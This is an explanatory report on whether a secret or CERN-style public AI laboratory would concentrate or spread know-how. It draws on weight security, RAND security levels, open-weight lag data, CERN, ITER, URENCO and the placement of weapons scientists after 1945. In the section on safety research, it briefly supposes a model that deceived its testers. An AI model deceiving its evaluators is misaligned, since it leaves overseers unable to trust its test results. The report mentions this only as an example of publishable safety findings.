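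A 30% fall would be a large effect in an AI race, but a secret public laboratory probably wouldn't cause one at the companies. They already hide most of their best work from one another, so if the laboratory hired one company's staff and published nothing, the other companies would lose access to very little. Hiring academics would have a larger effect, because academics publish their work.

The laboratory's own researchers would be better off than the scientists of 1914 because they could still read whatever outsiders published, but they would lose the chance to discuss outsiders' unpublished work with them. If the project were strictly compartmentalized, they might also miss useful results from inside it, as Los Alamos nearly did with uranium hydride.

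### What can an AI laboratory keep secret?

Model weights are the easiest thing to define and lock up, because they are a file, often terabytes in size, that few people need to read. They are also valuable to a thief, who gets the finished model without paying to train it. According to AI Frontiers, copying the file would be trivial for somebody with unrestricted access.

Selling access to a model gives rivals another way to copy it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, which reproduces much of its behaviour without access to its weights. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this to build its R1 model. Researchers have also recovered parts of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it questions. RAND's Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that people can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody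 knows how to offer the same guarantee for an AI model. A public laboratory could avoid the problem by never releasing its models, but then few people outside would benefit from them.

Written methods include code, recipes for preparing data, and records of failed experiments. They are the closest thing in AI to the inventions in Gross's study. Classification would probably prevent most of them from being published, but it would be less likely to stop a determined spy or an employee who remembers the main points.

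Secrecy rules are hard to apply to tacit knowledge. Suppose a researcher spends three years at a classified laboratory and then joins Anthropic. She is forbidden to describe the laboratory's secret methods, and she may sincerely try not to. But Anthropic has hired her for her judgment, and some of that judgment comes from secret experiments. If she advises a team against a design, nobody else can tell whether she is drawing on a classified result or on general experience, and she may not know either. Officials could enforce the rules loosely and let her know-how spread, or enforce them so strictly that she couldn't do frontier work at all after leaving the laboratory. Few people would join a laboratory that enforced the rules that strictly.

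The last kind of know-how is an idea that somebody else will soon have anyway. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. About four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published an account of how it had trained the model to reason in a similar way. If OpenAI is right about distillation, DeepSeek didn't do this entirely by itself. But developers everywhere had also learned from o1's release that the approach worked, and no secrecy rule could have prevented that once OpenAI had put the model on sale.

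### RAND's five security levels

The RAND study defines each security level by the attackers a developer should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everybody |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a limited effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
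| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

A top-level state agency may have more than 1,000 people, according to AI Frontiers. Its hackers can attack a lab's network while its recruiters look for agents among the staff and its engineers tamper with chips before they reach the lab. Other specialists might learn about a model from a data centre's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

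The people who handle the weights would therefore work under stricter rules than the government's existing ones for secure rooms. Those rooms have thick walls and armed guards, and people can't bring in phones, cameras or fitness trackers. Staff handling the weights would use computers with no connection to the outside world. They would also be closely monitored and have access only to the information their work required. Most employees wouldn't have to work under these rules.

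AI Frontiers first reported that Nevo said any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5, then corrected the article. He meant only a project so important that it had to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. A laboratory that mainly tested other developers' finished models might need less security, though it would still have to protect any unreleased weights that companies gave it.

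These security levels are designed to prevent theft, so they would do little to stop a researcher from resigning and taking her know-how to a competitor. A country worried mostly about foreign spies could benefit a lot from SL5 without slowing the race among its own companies.

### How long is a secret worth keeping?

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones roughly indicates how long a frontier developer keeps its advantage. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better, judged by scores on many benchmarks. On a stricter test, in which the open model must outscore the closed one, the lag is six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

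More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer for hacking, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

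The true lag may be longer than most of these numbers, because companies don't release all their best models and public benchmarks can't include the unreleased ones. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that people often test Chinese models through outside hosting services, which may run them badly and make the gap look bigger.

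A model that catches up on a benchmark may also be too large for most people to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips, which a rival company has but a hobbyist doesn't.

Even with these corrections, the lag is short compared with how long the secrecy rules would apply. A recruit waits eight months on average for a first Top Secret clearance. By then, the public could probably download a model about as good as the best one on sale when she applied. The secrecy agreement she signed would bind her for life.

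At the rate of progress RAND gave, a company four months behind in training methods can make up the difference with about 40% more chips. Those chips are expensive but well within reach of the largest companies.

However, the lag comes from an industry in which companies sell access to their models, lose staff to competitors and have imperfect security. A closed laboratory with good security might stay ahead for longer, but it is unlikely to match GCHQ's lead of several years, because far more people work on AI now than worked on cryptography in 1970. A lead of a few months might also become more valuable if AI systems take over much of the research and progress speeds up.

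A sensible laboratory would keep different secrets for different lengths of time. It would protect weights for as long as the model was worth stealing. Secrecy for most training methods would lapse after perhaps a year unless somebody made a case for renewing it, as the Invention Secrecy Act provides for patents. Instructions for getting a model to design a pathogen should stay secret much longer, because they remain dangerous however old they are.

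Officials may be reluctant to lift secrecy rules. During the Second World War, lifting a single patent secrecy order required four agencies to agree and could take two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe". Restricted Data has no expiry date, so it would be a bad model for most AI methods.

### The cost to safety research

Safety research depends heavily on outsiders looking for mistakes, because a project's builders can easily miss a flaw or have reasons to play it down. For example, in 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a secret cipher. The government invited five outside experts to examine the cipher, and they found no serious weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption while disabling the feature meant to let police read the messages. The invited experts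 had concentrated on the cipher, and the flaw was in another part of the system.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to provide some of this criticism inside a secret AI project. Technical staff could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel that had to resolve them, not just record them. A representative would present each objection so that the person who raised it could stay anonymous. The law would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely, which is easier to show than the "substantial and specific danger" that existing law requires. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate those risks.

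These are good ideas for any AI project, secret or not, but they help less when nobody inside has noticed a problem. Nobody had asked Blaze to test the part of the system that failed. A classified laboratory would also choose its critics from the small group of researchers with clearances.

The usual reply is that a laboratory can keep its training methods secret and still publish its safety results, which is true for many results. It can report that a model deceived its testers, and describe the test, without explaining how to build the model. The AI Security Institute already publishes findings about models whose weights it keeps confidential. Gross's contractors, who could share secret inventions with permission, offer a little historical support.

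It works less well for methods that make AI systems both safer and more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to get models to do what people wanted, and it then helped turn language models into successful products like ChatGPT. A reviewer in a secret laboratory would have good reason to withhold the next such method, even though other developers might need it to make their own systems safe.

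Outsiders would also have to trust the laboratory's choice of which results to publish, because they couldn't repeat experiments on models they weren't allowed to use and wouldn't know what had been withheld. CAISI's experience suggests that a government can stop publication altogether. A laboratory could reduce these problems by letting outside researchers test its models under supervision, and by publishing safety results automatically after, say, 60 days unless a reviewer gave written reasons not to. If reviews took as long as the wartime ones, a warning about a problem in a new model could come out after open models had developed the same problem.

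Open models also reduce the harm that secrecy does to safety research. An academic who can't examine the laboratory's newest system can download one that is perhaps four to eight months behind and look for the same faults. But she would miss dangers that first appear at the frontier, and she depends on companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give their models away. If the laboratory's secrecy lengthened that lag, it would slow the spread of know-how but also leave her studying older systems.

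## Would a CERN for AI concentrate know-how or spread it?

Secrecy rules only help a laboratory that tries to keep its know-how in-house, which CERN doesn't. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An AI laboratory that copied CERN closely would spread nearly everything it learned. Most people who propose a "CERN for AI" want to copy the shared funding but drop at least part of the duty to publish.

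### Who works at CERN

CERN's member states provide most of its funding, and larger economies pay more. Germany pays about 20% of the 2026 contributions and France about 13%, according to CERN. France's share is nearly 160 million Swiss francs, which implies total contributions of about 1.2 billion.

At the end of 2025 CERN had 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff and 12,639 "users", according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The staff are mainly engineers, technicians and administrators, according to CERN's information for local residents. The users are visiting scientists, mostly physicists sent by universities and institutes in their own countries. Some come for a seminar and others stay for years, and in 2017 they came from institutes in more than 70 countries, according to CERN's *our people*.

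Most of the physicists who do research at CERN work for other institutions. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, mistakenly says that CERN employs about 70% of the world's leading particle physicists, though it may well host that many. A physicist from Bologna who spends a year on a CERN experiment usually stays on her university's payroll and takes home what she learned. An AI laboratory on the same pattern would leave researchers on the payrolls of OpenAI and Google while giving them a place to share what they know.

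Many of CERN's own employees are also temporary. About 35% of staff have limited-duration contracts. According to a 2026 CERN vacancy notice, these can last five years, after which the holder may be able to apply for a permanent post. Another 1,235 people are fellows and graduates. CERN's *Research Fellowship (Experimental Physics)* lasts 24 months for most fellows.

If all limited contracts lasted five years and all fellows and graduates stayed for two, about 180 staff contracts would end and about 600 fellows and graduates would leave each year. Some of the 180 staff would get permanent posts. Most of the employees who carry knowledge out of CERN would therefore be early in their careers.

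### How knowledge leaves CERN

CERN requires its own authors to make their research free to read and encourages visiting scientists to do the same. It also treats commercial use as part of its duty. According to CERN, its 2018 policy on spin-off companies cites the CERN Convention as a reason to make results available to society.

Suppliers learn from CERN too. Summarising a study of its economic benefits, CERN (2026) reports that firms increased their stock of patents by 15% on average within five years of their first CERN order, compared with similar firms that had no dealings with the laboratory. Their intangible assets grew by 63%. Some of these firms were probably already improving when they won the order, and CERN has an interest in publicising flattering results. Still, a firm that learns to make better magnets for CERN can sell them to other customers.

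The best-known example is the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN in 1989 to help physicists share information, and CERN gave the software away in 1993.

CERN's members lose very little by publishing openly because no company is trying to build a rival collider. An AI laboratory that published a better way to train models would give it to several companies that could use it within weeks.

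### Brundage would secure the building first

Brundage would have countries and companies develop AI together for civilian use, in four overlapping steps:

1. They would design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They would speed up safety research and agree on a plan for building more powerful systems.
3. They would pool computing power, staff and secret methods to build those systems.
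4. They would distribute the benefits around the world.

Brundage wants protection at the highest of RAND's five security levels in place before the companies begin the main pooling of their methods. If they pooled their best methods before securing them, a single spy could steal what it now takes several break-ins to get.

Nobody would have to change employers during the early steps. Companies might share a site's guards and power supply but keep separate chips. They would test one another's models for dangerous behaviour, which they rarely do now. Outside scientists could study how the most capable models work, either on site or through specially designed software, without taking the weights away.

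As part of the first step, Brundage would also test whether the project could divide its algorithmic secrets among teams. One team might know how to train a model on huge amounts of text, and another how to run it efficiently, so any one leaker could reveal less. He isn't sure this would work. It would strain the project's culture, and if it made outsiders too suspicious, the project might have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else.

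Brundage doesn't want a secret organisation, though. He thinks too much secrecy would deprive the people designing its security of useful criticism and make other countries suspect that the project was really an attempt to race ahead. He wants strong protection for whistleblowers and public discussion of how much risk to accept.

In the final step, people everywhere would get some remote access to the best systems, perhaps with limits on use, and freer access to weaker versions. The project might also release some weaker models for anyone to download. Brundage's plan would spread the use of AI widely but keep the knowledge of how to build the best systems inside the project. A hospital in Kenya could ask the best model for help with a diagnosis without learning how to train one.

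Companies could join a CERN for AI gradually. One might commit 1% of its computing power, another might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Commitments could also take effect only once enough companies had signed. These arrangements protect companies from committing alone, but they also give each company several chances to leave with whatever it has learned.

### A European laboratory with two kinds of research

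Juijn and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, want a laboratory that would help Europe catch up with the United States and China. They propose one main site for researchers and one to five sites for computers. They budget for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 each, or €1.5 billion a year, which is more than CERN's member states pay for all of CERN.

Computers would cost much more than people. The laboratory would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips. That equals about a million H100s, or roughly what OpenAI's site in Abilene has now.

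*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned this outline into a detailed design with two kinds of research programme. In distributed programmes, a director would fund and coordinate teams at universities and companies across Europe. Programmes that produced sensitive results, such as new hacking techniques, would nearly always use in-house teams with few outside collaborators. Most programmes would last five to seven years and then focus on putting their results to use.

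The distributed programmes would clearly spread know-how. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that scientists and engineers will take techniques back to their home institutions. The in-house programmes would keep know-how to themselves for longer, though the plan is still to release or license most breakthroughs at the end.

The laboratory would at first let anyone download the weights of its largest models. Once that became too risky, it would license the weights to vetted companies in return for funding. If a model posed extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use the model only on the laboratory's computers.

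The large team of "systems engineers" that Petropoulos and colleagues want would fit badly with the security plans. These engineers would follow work across the whole laboratory, talk regularly to companies, and match discoveries with practical needs. This is a good way to stop research from sitting unused, but it would give the engineers some knowledge of everything and contacts throughout the industry, a combination that Brundage's divisions are meant to prevent. The laboratory could keep them out of the sensitive programmes, but those programmes would then lose much of the benefit.

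### What the EU has paid for

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to propose a European AI research council that would pool resources much as CERN does. The EU has since funded a much looser arrangement.

The Commission's chief scientific advisers had recommended a distributed institute for AI in science earlier that year. It would give scientists in every field computing power, good data and help using AI. The Commission adopted much of this idea in RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE is a "virtual" institute that supports researchers at existing institutions.

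RAISE's pilot budget is about 0.3% of the three-year budget the Centre for Future Generations wants, and the EU doesn't appear to have funded a central laboratory on anything like that larger scale since. RAISE should spread AI skills to biologists and climate scientists, but it has little frontier know-how to concentrate and doesn't take researchers out of the leading companies.

Von der Leyen has also compared the EU's planned gigafactories to CERN. They would be shared data centres, so researchers could use them without changing jobs. The EU's smaller "AI Factories" already give start-ups and scientists access to public supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the EU capped computing investment at €400 million for each factory, enough for about 5,000 superchips, a fortieth of the number in the Centre's plan.

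Hiring could be as hard as funding. Petropoulos and colleagues think the best legal form for their laboratory is a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that can combine public and private money and set its own employment terms. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, missed its recruitment target for 2023, according to the EU's auditors. It added 21 people, for a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues blame this partly on restrictive hiring conditions that EuroHPC chose for itself. A new laboratory could choose better conditions, but it would need more than eighty times as many people.

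### Governments that see more than one use for pooled chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, presents a joint AI "megaproject" as one way governments could use their influence over AI chips. It lists changing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing AI development among countries as separate options.

People who call for a CERN for AI often conflate different aims. A government could pool chips to speed up AI development, or slow it by limiting everyone's chips, which wouldn't require a laboratory. If it wanted to help poorer countries develop AI, it would have to share chips, know-how or both. A joint laboratory could serve any of these aims, so calling it a "CERN for AI" gives little indication of whether it would concentrate know-how or spread it.

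### ITER shares what it learns with every member

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is probably the clearest example of a laboratory that exists partly to spread know-how among its members. The members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) share intellectual property on equal terms, and the project must make its scientific results widely available after allowing time to protect inventions.

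The members supply most of the reactor as finished parts instead of money, and several often make the same kind of part. For example, six of them produced superconducting cable for one set of magnets. A single supplier would have been simpler, but each member wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor.

ITER, which splits its work among its members, now plans to begin research in 2034, well over a decade later than they expected when they signed the agreement in 2006. The project would be extremely difficult anyway, but splitting the work has added to the delays, and some large pieces arrived with the wrong dimensions.

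If a joint AI laboratory adopted ITER's rules, an American training method would become available to the other member countries, possibly including China. The laboratory might also be slow, as ITER is, but that wouldn't do much to slow AI development if companies outside it could use the shared methods at their usual speed.

### A translator at a Dutch centrifuge plant

The multinational company URENCO is an example of how know-how can escape even when the members are few and friendly. In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together using centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs. Each country contributed its own technology.

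In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that was a contractor for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he helped translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge and spent time at the enrichment plant in Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

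The collaboration made part of this theft possible, because Germany had shared its design with its partners and a contractor's employee in the Netherlands could read about it. URENCO's secrets were only as safe as the least careful firm with access to them. A joint AI laboratory would have the same problem with cloud providers, chip suppliers and the universities that sent it visitors.

Khan's customers also needed more than documents. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts but gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Pakistan had a large team of engineers and Khan himself, who had spent more than three years around people who built centrifuges. It also had more time and a stronger industrial base, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of Khan's experience, but it fits the usual findings about tacit knowledge.

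AI secrets probably go out of date much faster than centrifuge designs. Iran was still running centrifuges based on one of the stolen designs about forty years after the theft, while a training method might give a rival an advantage for a few months. But a thief with enough chips can use stolen weights immediately, without building a factory first.

URENCO's technology has since spread in a more controlled way. A French enrichment plant uses its centrifuges as "black boxes", so the operator can run the machines but has no access to the details of how they work. Similarly, an AI laboratory can let people use a model without giving them the weights. This protects know-how less well, because a customer can train another model on the model's answers.

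### Six choices that decide where know-how goes

| Choice | Concentrates know-how | Spreads know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A few countries with similar security rules | Many countries with equal rights to the results |
| Staffing | Long careers at the laboratory | Visitors, secondments and short contracts |
| Publication | Training methods stay secret | Researchers publish their methods |
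| Access to weights | People use models on the laboratory's computers | Companies license the weights, or anyone downloads them |
| Compartmentalisation | Each team knows only its own methods | Staff move freely between teams |
| Private frontier work | It stops, at least in member countries | It continues, and companies hire former staff |

CERN's practices spread know-how in nearly every row of the table that applies to it. Brundage leans towards concentrating know-how on weights, publication and compartmentalisation, but he wants membership to begin with a limited group and eventually include every country. The European plan's in-house programmes would mostly concentrate know-how, while its distributed ones would spread it.

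Staffing may matter most, because researchers can take secrets with them when they leave. Suppose five companies each send 20 researchers to work together on training methods for two years, and then all 100 return to their companies. Each company gets back 20 people who have spent two years learning from the other four companies' staff. Even if the laboratory kept its weights secret and published nothing, it would have spread know-how faster than the job market does now.

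Long careers would prevent much of that, but they are harder to recruit for. Companies pay far more, and researchers who fear losing touch with the frontier may not want to commit to ten years. A laboratory could accept short stays from people who test finished models and ask for longer ones from people who learn how to train models, but the second group are the people companies most want to hire.

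Compartmentalisation would limit what departing staff could take with them, but a large training run combines many areas of research, and its managers need to understand how those areas interact. They would know the most and probably get the best job offers.

The last row affects all the others. If private frontier work continued, anyone who left the laboratory would have several employers eager to use her know-how. If it stopped in every member country, she could work on something else or move to a non-member country. Neither Brundage nor Petropoulos and colleagues propose closing the existing companies. Brundage wants his project to complement them and gradually become the leader in advanced AI. He leaves open whether competing with it at the frontier would eventually be illegal.

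A CERN for AI would therefore spread know-how by default. To concentrate it, the project would have to differ from CERN at least on staffing and publication, and probably on most of the other choices too.

### More members make it fairer and harder to protect

Brundage's moral case for a joint project is that everyone is exposed to the risks of very powerful AI, so everyone should have a say in it and share the benefits. On this view, a laboratory run by three rich countries would have only a slightly better claim than a company to decide for the world.

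More members also mean more places for secrets to leak. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of leaking something important in a given year, and the leaks are independent. With three members, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. With 25 members, roughly as many as CERN has, it is about 72%. The 5% is invented, and a real laboratory would share less with members it trusted less. Keeping countries out is also risky, since a country with no share in the project has more reason to spy on it or build a rival.

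Brundage proposes separating control of the project from access to its technology. Representatives of many countries could decide how the models should behave and how much risk to accept, such as whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acceptable, without needing the training code. The weights would stay in a few secure buildings.

A member needs to know whether the estimate of one in a million is reliable. Petropoulos and colleagues want independent experts to advise each member, and they accept that those experts must see enough of the work to give useful advice. The more a member can check for itself, the more its experts will know about how the systems work. A small group of long-serving inspectors would probably carry away less know-how than a new delegation from every country each year, but some members would have to trust inspectors they hadn't chosen.

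Countries also expect a return on their money. CERN measures whether each country's firms win a fair share of its contracts. In 2025 it classed 25 countries as poorly balanced on industrial services, and only ten as balanced. Members of an AI laboratory would presumably press for local jobs, contracts and computers, each of which would bring some know-how. The European plan partly depends on this, because it uses the distributed programmes to give more countries a reason to pay.

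Petropoulos and colleagues suggest different levels of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and have access to cloud services and to less sensitive research. The founders would be EU and associated European countries, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. This seems workable, though a partial member might doubt that it was getting anything it couldn't buy from OpenAI.

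Members that passed on technology without permission could lose their votes, their access or, in the worst case, their membership. Expulsion protects only knowledge gained afterwards. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, several hundred scientists linked to Russian institutes lost their access but kept what they had learned from decades of joint work. ITER has kept Russia as a member since the invasion of Ukraine, partly because the reactor needs Russian parts.

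Wide membership also creates a political risk. Brundage worries that a country with a secret AI project could vote to slow the joint one and use the time to catch up. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no stake in any competing project. They would still depend on experts to explain the issues, and many of those experts would come from the member countries.

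### The case for spreading know-how on purpose

So far containment has looked like the goal, but some people would rather the laboratory shared as much as it safely could.

Europe's reasons are mostly economic. A start-up in Warsaw can't afford to train a large model, but it could adapt one that a public laboratory had given away. Petropoulos and colleagues also think companies and hospitals will adopt AI sooner if they can trust it. They would reserve at least a quarter of the laboratory's resources for foundational work, such as understanding what happens inside models and making them more reliable. Other developers would need access to this research to use it to make their own systems safer.

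If one project has the best models and the only people who know how to build them, whoever controls it could gain enormous influence over everyone else. Brundage warns that a badly designed joint project could make this concentration of power much worse. His voting rules and whistleblower protections would help, but only as long as the people running the project obeyed them. Having capable developers in several countries is a cruder check, but it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour inside the project. The plan in *AI 2040* goes further and relies on making AI research public.

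The main argument against sharing is that it is irreversible. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights and then finds that the model can help somebody make a biological weapon, copies will already be all over the world. Sharing training methods also helps more groups build powerful systems, including groups that would skip the safety work.

Petropoulos and colleagues' three stages are a reasonable compromise, because the laboratory would share freely until a model became dangerous. The main weakness of this approach is that other developers may have different limits. If a company releases an equally capable model a few months later, the European laboratory has delayed the danger by only those few months. It could still use that time to warn people what the model can do and help them prepare.

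## Has employing weapons scientists kept their skills from spreading?

Governments have twice since 1945 hired or paid large numbers of weapons scientists, partly to keep them from working for somebody else. The United States did this with German specialists after the Second World War, and a group of governments did it with Soviet scientists after the Cold War. Neither case was a controlled experiment, but both are closer precedents than Los Alamos or CERN for employing AI researchers to keep their know-how from spreading.

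### Operation Paperclip

The US military began recruiting German specialists in July 1945 under the name Project Overcast. *Programs of denial* (2019), a master's thesis from Washington State University, says the military planned a short operation to develop technology for use against Japan, with the Germans kept in military custody throughout. Japan surrendered within weeks, but the recruiting continued. By March 1946 the program had become Project Paperclip, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*.

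Through Paperclip, the US government wanted to use German specialists for American research and to deny them to the Soviet Union, according to a briefing for a US advisory committee published by the National Security Archive. As many as 1,600 specialists eventually came, though some sources include their families in that figure.

American officers first tried to deny the specialists to the Soviet Union while leaving them in Germany and Austria, but this didn't work. On 17 July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, who commanded US forces in Europe, advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff to abandon this approach and move the most important people out with their families, according to papers in the CIA's *Project Paperclip* file. In a later paper, officials admitted that if they refused a scientist permission to leave, nothing could stop him "merely walking across the border" into the French or Soviet zone.

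Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the V-2 rocket's guidance system, had already taken a Soviet job in Germany, turning down an American contract that would have separated him from his family.

### The Soviet removal of October 1946

The western Allies had also taken specialists from Thuringia, which US troops occupied first and then handed over to the Soviet Union. Some went willingly and others under pressure, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. Stalin at first set up design offices in East Germany for the specialists who remained, but later decided to move people and equipment to the Soviet Union.

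Soviet officials listed 2,200 specialists, 1,250 of them in aviation, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. Early on 22 October 1946, soldiers arrived at their homes and told them they were leaving. Gröttrup left on one of the trains. The organisers had ordered German managers to keep quiet so nobody would flee to the West, according to the enthusiasts' site Aviation of World War II.

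Each side's recruiting gave the other a reason to hurry. Soviet officials could see their rivals taking people they wanted, and planned the October operation to stop more of them from escaping. American officials then used lists of Germans believed to be in the Soviet Union as evidence that their own efforts had fallen short. In 1951 they were still running a scheme for the "employment and denial" of leading German and Austrian scientists.

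American recruiting under Paperclip probably made the Soviet removal more urgent, but it wasn't the only cause. Stalin wanted the technology anyway, and he couldn't easily leave the design offices in Germany because the Allies had banned weapons work there.

### What each side gained

The United States recruited Wernher von Braun and many of the engineers who had built the V-2. They worked for the Army and later for NASA, where von Braun led the development of the Saturn V rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. He stayed in government until 1972. But at first he had few attractive alternatives, because Germany was in ruins and the Allies had forbidden rocket development there.

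The Soviet Union got 177 German rocket specialists, by RussianSpaceWeb's count. They helped Soviet engineers understand and copy the V-2, and by 1948 the Soviet Union was testing its own version. Sergei Korolev, the main Soviet rocket designer, hadn't wanted them. His colleague Boris Chertok recalls in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* that Korolev saw them as potential competitors. Soviet officials soon kept the Germans away from the main programme, and most went home during the 1950s.

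In October 1957 Korolev's team launched the first satellite, nearly four months before von Braun's team helped launch the first American one, so hiring the best-known German engineers didn't keep the United States ahead. The Soviet Union needed only enough Germans to teach its own engineers, who then continued the work without them.

The Americans also collected a huge number of documents. Hundreds of technicians searched German universities and factories for "intellectual reparations", according to *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, Physics Today's review of a book by the historian Douglas O'Reagan. A second review, The National Interest's *Did Nazi Germany's Technology Turn America Into a Military Superpower*, reports that the results disappointed the Americans. This may be because documents are a poor substitute for the people who wrote them, or because German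 technology was less advanced than its reputation suggested.

The centrifuge shows what can happen when a government lets its specialists leave. Gernot Zippe, a captured Austrian engineer, helped the Soviet Union develop an efficient machine for enriching uranium. Before releasing him in 1956, Soviet officials kept him away from secret work for about two years, a longer version of Google DeepMind's reported waiting periods. The delay did little to contain his knowledge, since he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia, and URENCO's machines, including those Khan copied, derive from the same design.

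### The Moscow center

After 1991 the main worry was that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Some were desperate. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear weapons laboratory, killed himself after his employees had gone more than five months without pay, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

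The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which started work in March 1994. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, such as developing cancer drugs or making reactors safer. By March 2001 it had received $283 million for projects, about 45% of it from the United States, 35% from the EU and 13% from Japan, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Donors also funded a smaller sister center in Kyiv.

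Scientists applied through their institutes, and their own government had to approve each proposal and certify their weapons expertise. American officials then checked that the research was worthwhile and had no obvious military use. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites, for example, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team.

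The centers paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Fifty days of grant work paid roughly as much as an average Russian earned in a year.

By the end of 2000 the two centers had employed about 21,000 senior scientists. Estimates of how many the Soviet Union had left behind ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the centers had reached between 28% and 70% of them. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* gives its own total by December 2017 as more than 76,000 experts across the former Soviet Union, with $569 million in research grants, or about $7,500 per person over more than two decades.

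Few of these people worked for the centers full-time. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer and only 207 worked 200 days or more. They could spend the rest of their time working for their institutes, including on Russian nuclear weapons. This concerned the donors less than scientists taking jobs in Iran would have, but it means the grants supplemented weapons work more often than they replaced it.

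The centers also couldn't reach everyone they worried about. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the donors couldn't pay the scientists there.

Russia eventually decided it no longer needed the help. President Dmitry Medvedev's office announced in August 2010 that the country would withdraw from the ISTC, leaving 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million to wind down. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* quotes Russia's ambassador in Washington, Sergei Kislyak, saying "the mission has been accomplished". Russia may also have withdrawn because its officials disliked receiving aid and worried that joint projects would reveal secrets. The ISTC moved to Kazakhstan in 2015.

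Western experts disagreed about what it had achieved. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called it a lifeline for people who might have become desperate enough to sell their services. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought it had probably undone any good by keeping weapons institutes in business.

### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

The best evidence comes from a survey by Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. They questioned 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused them access, so they could not survey the country's nuclear weapons designers and instead surveyed scientists in other fields that could be relevant to weapons. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

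*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. In a 2004 talk, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, Ball put the share at 21% overall, with 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the rest. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go than the others.

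Ball concluded that the programmes work, which is plausible, but the survey can't establish this because the grants weren't awarded at random. A scientist who wins a grant is likely to have Western colleagues, good English and research that interests foreigners, any of which might make a job in North Korea less appealing. Ball and Gerber also found that Russian grants made no difference, which suggests that money wasn't all that mattered. Contact with Western scientists may have been important, or Western donors may have chosen people who were already less likely to leave.

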